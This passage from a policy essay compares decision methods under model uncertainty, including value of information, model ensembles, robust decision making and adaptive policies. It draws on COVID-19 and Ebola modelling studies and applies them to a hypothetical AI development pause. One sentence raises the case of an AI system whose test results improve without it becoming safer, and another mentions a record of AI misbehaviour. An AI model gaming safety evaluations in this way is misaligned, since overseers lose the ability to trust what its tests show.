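The first term is the average loss from the best single choice the government can make without knowing which model is right, which is 73. The second is the average loss if it learns the right model before choosing. It would then pause under model A and carry on under the other two, for an average loss of (44 + 75 + 75) / 3 = 64.7. The information is therefore worth about 8.3 points, which is also the average regret from pausing. This is about four times the 2-point advantage of pausing over carrying on.

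Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. If the government gave model A a weight of 90 percent and split the rest evenly, learning which model is correct would be worth only 1.25 points, since it would nearly always confirm the choice to pause.

The government does not need to know which of the three models is right. Learning only whether safety research works would separate model A from the other two, and would be worth the full 8.3 points because the government would carry on under either of the others. Learning only whether the danger comes from steps or from time would be worth 6.7 points, because it would leave models A and B unresolved. The productivity of research looked like the best thing to measure because it could settle the sign of the effect, and it is also the most useful for the decision.

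### Agreement on the order of the options

Models that disagree about the size of every effect may still rank the options in the same order, and someone choosing an option needs only the ranking. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sixteen groups used 17 models to project outcomes in an American county of about 100,000 people from May to November 2020. The county had closed its nonessential workplaces and could keep them closed, reopen them when cases fell to 5 percent of their peak, reopen them two weeks after the peak, or reopen them immediately.

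Projected infections after immediate reopening varied widely between models, but every model projected more infections under that option than under any other. In the combined results, each of the four options did better than every less strict one on infections, deaths, peak hospital admissions and the chance of a new outbreak.

| Option | Fall in infections compared with immediate reopening | Days closed |
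|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 82 percent | 184 |
| Reopen at 5 percent of peak | 66 percent | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after peak | 46 percent | 96 |

The order of the options reverses in the last column. Shea and colleagues had hoped that reopening at a low level of cases might protect health almost as well as staying closed, but no such compromise appeared. Officials could therefore learn from the models' agreement how the options compared on health, but to decide how many days of closure a health gain was worth, they also needed to know its size.

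The shape of the uncertainty also matters. Median peak hospital admissions were similar for staying closed and for reopening two weeks after the peak, but the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11 percent for staying closed and 34 percent for reopening. Neither a ranking nor a median would have shown that difference.

Shea and colleagues did not expect such consistent rankings, given how little anyone knew about the measures at the time. The consistency is less surprising because the four options were degrees of the same measure. Any model in which people infect one another at work would probably rank them in this order. The researchers later compared the projections with 84 real counties that had kept restrictions in place. The median county had 48 deaths, against a projected 73. This supports the projections for that option but can't test the ranking, because the comparison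 included no counties that chose the others.

Comparing different kinds of intervention is a harder test. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) reran 37 published Ebola models with five different control measures. The models' widely differing forecasts had caused alarm during the 2014 outbreak. Without any control measure, the number of cases in a simulated population of 10,000 ranged from 184 to 9,887.

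Making funerals safer, so that mourners don't catch the virus from the body, gave the fewest cases in 22 of the 37 models. Reducing transmission in the community was best in 10, reducing the death rate among patients in 3, and reducing transmission in hospitals in 2. Getting more patients into hospital was never best. Reducing community transmission ranked first or second in 33 models, and safer funerals did in 29.

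Li and colleagues then calculated the value of information. Knowing which model was right would have reduced the expected number of cases by 11 percent. Knowing only which of four basic structures was right would have achieved 82 percent of that reduction. Knowing only whether the epidemic would be small, medium or large would have achieved 12 percent of it, even though people had argued about the epidemic's size.

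The consensus on funerals is weaker than the count makes it look. Of the 22 models in which safer funerals came out best, 21 had no separate stage for funerals. To simulate the measure in these models, Li and colleagues had to assume what share of transmission took place at funerals, which they took from the average inputs of the eight most detailed models. The 17 simplest models relied on the same averages, so their results had little room to differ on which kind of transmission to reduce. Yet in six of the eight detailed models, reducing community transmission came out best. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may have made the comparison less fair and that some of the differences between structures may come from them, which would also affect the 82 percent figure.

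The ranking also assumed that every measure would change its target by 30 percent. If officials could cut community transmission by 50 percent while the other measures stayed at 30 percent, reducing community transmission would be the best choice in 32 of the 37 models. How much health workers can achieve may therefore matter more than which model is right. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* assesses both kinds of uncertainty together, also using a large ensemble of Ebola models.

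For AI, such comparisons would need several models that give numbers for the same list of measures. Jackson and colleagues note that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for comparing policies. But in all three models of a pause, a year with safety research is never riskier than an idle year. The risk is 39, 75 or 90 percent with research, and 75, 75 or 90 percent without it. A government that has decided to pause should therefore encourage research whichever model it believes. The comparison does not help decide whether to pause at all, and the models still disagree on that question.

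### Looking for the conditions of failure

Robust decision making starts with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts run the policy through a very large number of possible futures and look for conditions shared by the ones in which it does badly. Officials can then judge whether those conditions are likely, or change the policy to cope with them.

*Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 78 plans for lifting pandemic restrictions. In each plan, restrictions tightened as infections rose, and a "level of caution" set how strongly they responded. The researchers combined 100 sets of values that fitted past deaths with 200 sets for unknowns such as how well vaccines would prevent transmission. They ran all 78 plans in the resulting 20,000 futures, for a total of 1.56 million simulations.

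For each plan they calculated two kinds of regret, one for deaths and one for days under restrictions. A plan resembling California's, with a fixed caution level of 6, had a regret of 12 deaths per 100,000 people and 238 days. This means that in three quarters of the futures, it caused at most 12 more deaths per 100,000 than the plan with the fewest deaths in that future. The regret for days is defined the same way. A plan that started at a caution level of 24 and dropped to a tenth of that in July 2021 had a lower regret on both measures, 9 deaths and 213 days, so officials could prefer it without deciding how to weigh deaths against days of restrictions.

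Plans with fixed thresholds, except the strictest and the most relaxed, were consistently worse on both counts than some plan that began strictly and relaxed later. The researchers attribute this to vaccination, which first protected the people most likely to die and so made each later infection less deadly on average. However, all 20,000 futures came from one epidemic model, and they varied its numbers much more thoroughly than its structure.

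An analyst can use the same method to find when an AI pause would fail. The pause in the example has to lower the risk by more than 5 points to be worthwhile. If all the danger comes from steps, the pause fails when a month of safety research removes less than about 1.2 percent of later hazard. If all the danger comes from a constant hazard during the takeoff period, that threshold rises to about 6.9 percent. Gan's figure of 8.3 percent is above both thresholds, though it is fitted rather than measured. The government can now debate whether a month of research is likely to remove 7 percent of later hazard, which experiments could inform, instead of how much weight model C deserves.

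Gan also points out that every rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. Fixed shares of computing power set the dates when new capabilities arrive, but the risk then depends on how productive research turns out to be. A ceiling on monthly risk limits the risk instead, and unproductive research then delays new capabilities. The choice between these rules depends on whether unexpected risk or unexpected delay would be easier to bear.

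### Policies that wait for a signal

Under an adaptive policy, policymakers decide in advance how they will respond if a certain signal appears. Many reopening plans worked this way, with restrictions that rose and fell with cases. *Control fast or control smart* describes a proposal by Hutber and colleagues to use the number of cases in the first 14 days of an outbreak to decide whether to begin emergency vaccination. In simulations, this number was strongly correlated with the outbreak's final size and duration.

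The government in the pause example could start with a three-month pause and extend it to twelve months only if safety research proved productive. Suppose three months are enough to find out, and the loss from pausing builds up evenly, so that stopping after three months means a loss of 1.25 points. Under model C, the three extra months of exposure would raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent.

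| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 31 |
| Twelve months | 44 | 80 | 95 | 73 | 20 |
| Three months, then continue only if research works | 44 | 76 | 81 | 67 | 6 |

The trial pause has a lower average loss and less regret than either of the other plans. Even if the government misread the evidence one time in five under every model, the average loss would be about 70. Maximin still favours no pause, because its worst-case loss is 75, compared with 81 for the trial pause.

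All this requires a signal that differs between the models. A record of misbehaviour may not provide one, as EleutherAI's two worlds showed. A trial pause would also go wrong if safety research improved an AI system's test results without making it safer, because the government would then keep pausing under models B and C too.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove a worst-case result for one kind of adaptive policy. They consider a firm that learns about a technology by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays any benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it wants to expand more than society would like because it keeps a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

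The regulator first works out how far it would scale the technology by each date if it were in charge, given what it would know by then. That path becomes a cap, which moves as new evidence arrives. The firm may go slower but not faster. In the model, no other scheme of caps or taxes gives society a better guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have.

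The proof relies on the fact that when such a firm holds back, society would also want it to. Suppose a project brings a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a harm of 10 if it is dangerous, but the firm bears only half of the harm. Society wants the project if the chance of safety is above one half, while the firm wants it if the chance is above one third. If the firm declines, it must believe the chance is below one third, so society would also want to stop. The cap limits the damage when the firm is too eager, and the freedom to go slower lets society benefit from what only the firm knows.

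Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that both provides the guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. Other policies can provide the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator could later do better by changing them, and a firm that foresees this may act on it.

This "worst case" is narrower than the one that concerns the government in the pause example. It covers what the firm knows and wants, but it assumes that the regulator and the firm start from the same belief about how likely the technology is to be dangerous. Society has no protection if that belief is badly wrong. The result also holds for technologies that become safer while society waits, but only if the regulator knows how fast this happens, which is where Models A and B differ. The model also includes no rival firm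 or country, and it does not settle where the limits on AI should be.

### Objections and replies

Critics of worst-case rules complain that a single implausible model can determine the decision, and in the pause example they are right. If the benefit in model A were 24 points instead of 36, the worst regret from not pausing would fall to 19, just below the 20 from pausing, and the minimax regret choice would change from pausing to not pausing. Anyone who wanted a particular answer could get it by adding a suitably extreme model.

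One remedy is to ignore the most extreme results. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues judged each plan by its 75th-percentile regret across futures, whereas minimax regret uses the maximum. Changing the percentile altered the ranking of some plans but not the main finding about fixed thresholds. However, using the 75th percentile disregards the worst quarter of futures, which is much harder to defend when they contain the catastrophe. It may be better to keep the suspect model and report how much weight it would need to change the decision. If model A has a weight of one third, pausing is better on average unless model C gets more than about 47 percent. A critic who thinks model C deserves 5 percent can then see that it doesn't change the decision.

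Critics of averaging make the opposite complaint, that it hides disagreement between models. Pausing has a 2-point advantage on average, but one model predicts a net gain of 31 points and the other two predict net losses of 5 and 20. If three ministers each believed a different model, they would reject the pause by two votes to one.

For someone who gives the models equal weight, the average is still the right guide. That person's probability of catastrophe is 68 percent with the pause and 75 percent without it, and those figures already include the disagreement between the models. The average can't settle a dispute between people who weight the models differently, which is another reason to list each model's result. Listing them can also reveal compromises. The minister who believes model A loses nothing by accepting the three-month trial instead of the full pause, and the other two give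 up much less.

The remaining objection is that gathering information takes time, and harm may occur in the meantime. This is a good reason to subtract the losses incurred while learning from the value of what is learned. In the pause example, learning the truth immediately and without loss would be worth 8.3 points. The trial pause improves the average by only 5.8 points compared with a full pause, so learning through the trial loses about 2.5 points. *Control fast or control smart* describes studies of disease control that make the same kind of comparison using a method from finance for pricing the option to act later.

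Decision-makers can act while they gather information. Shea and colleagues had their first results about a month after the project began and final ones a month later, and they suggest using the first round for an interim decision in an emergency. The second round was useful because, in the first, the groups had counted days of closure from different starting dates, and several had found that one of the reopening conditions never occurred in their models. A government could likewise impose a short pause while the evidence comes in, and lift it if the evidence is unfavorable. But under model C, the three months of the pause add 5 points to the risk, and lifting the pause doesn't reverse that increase.
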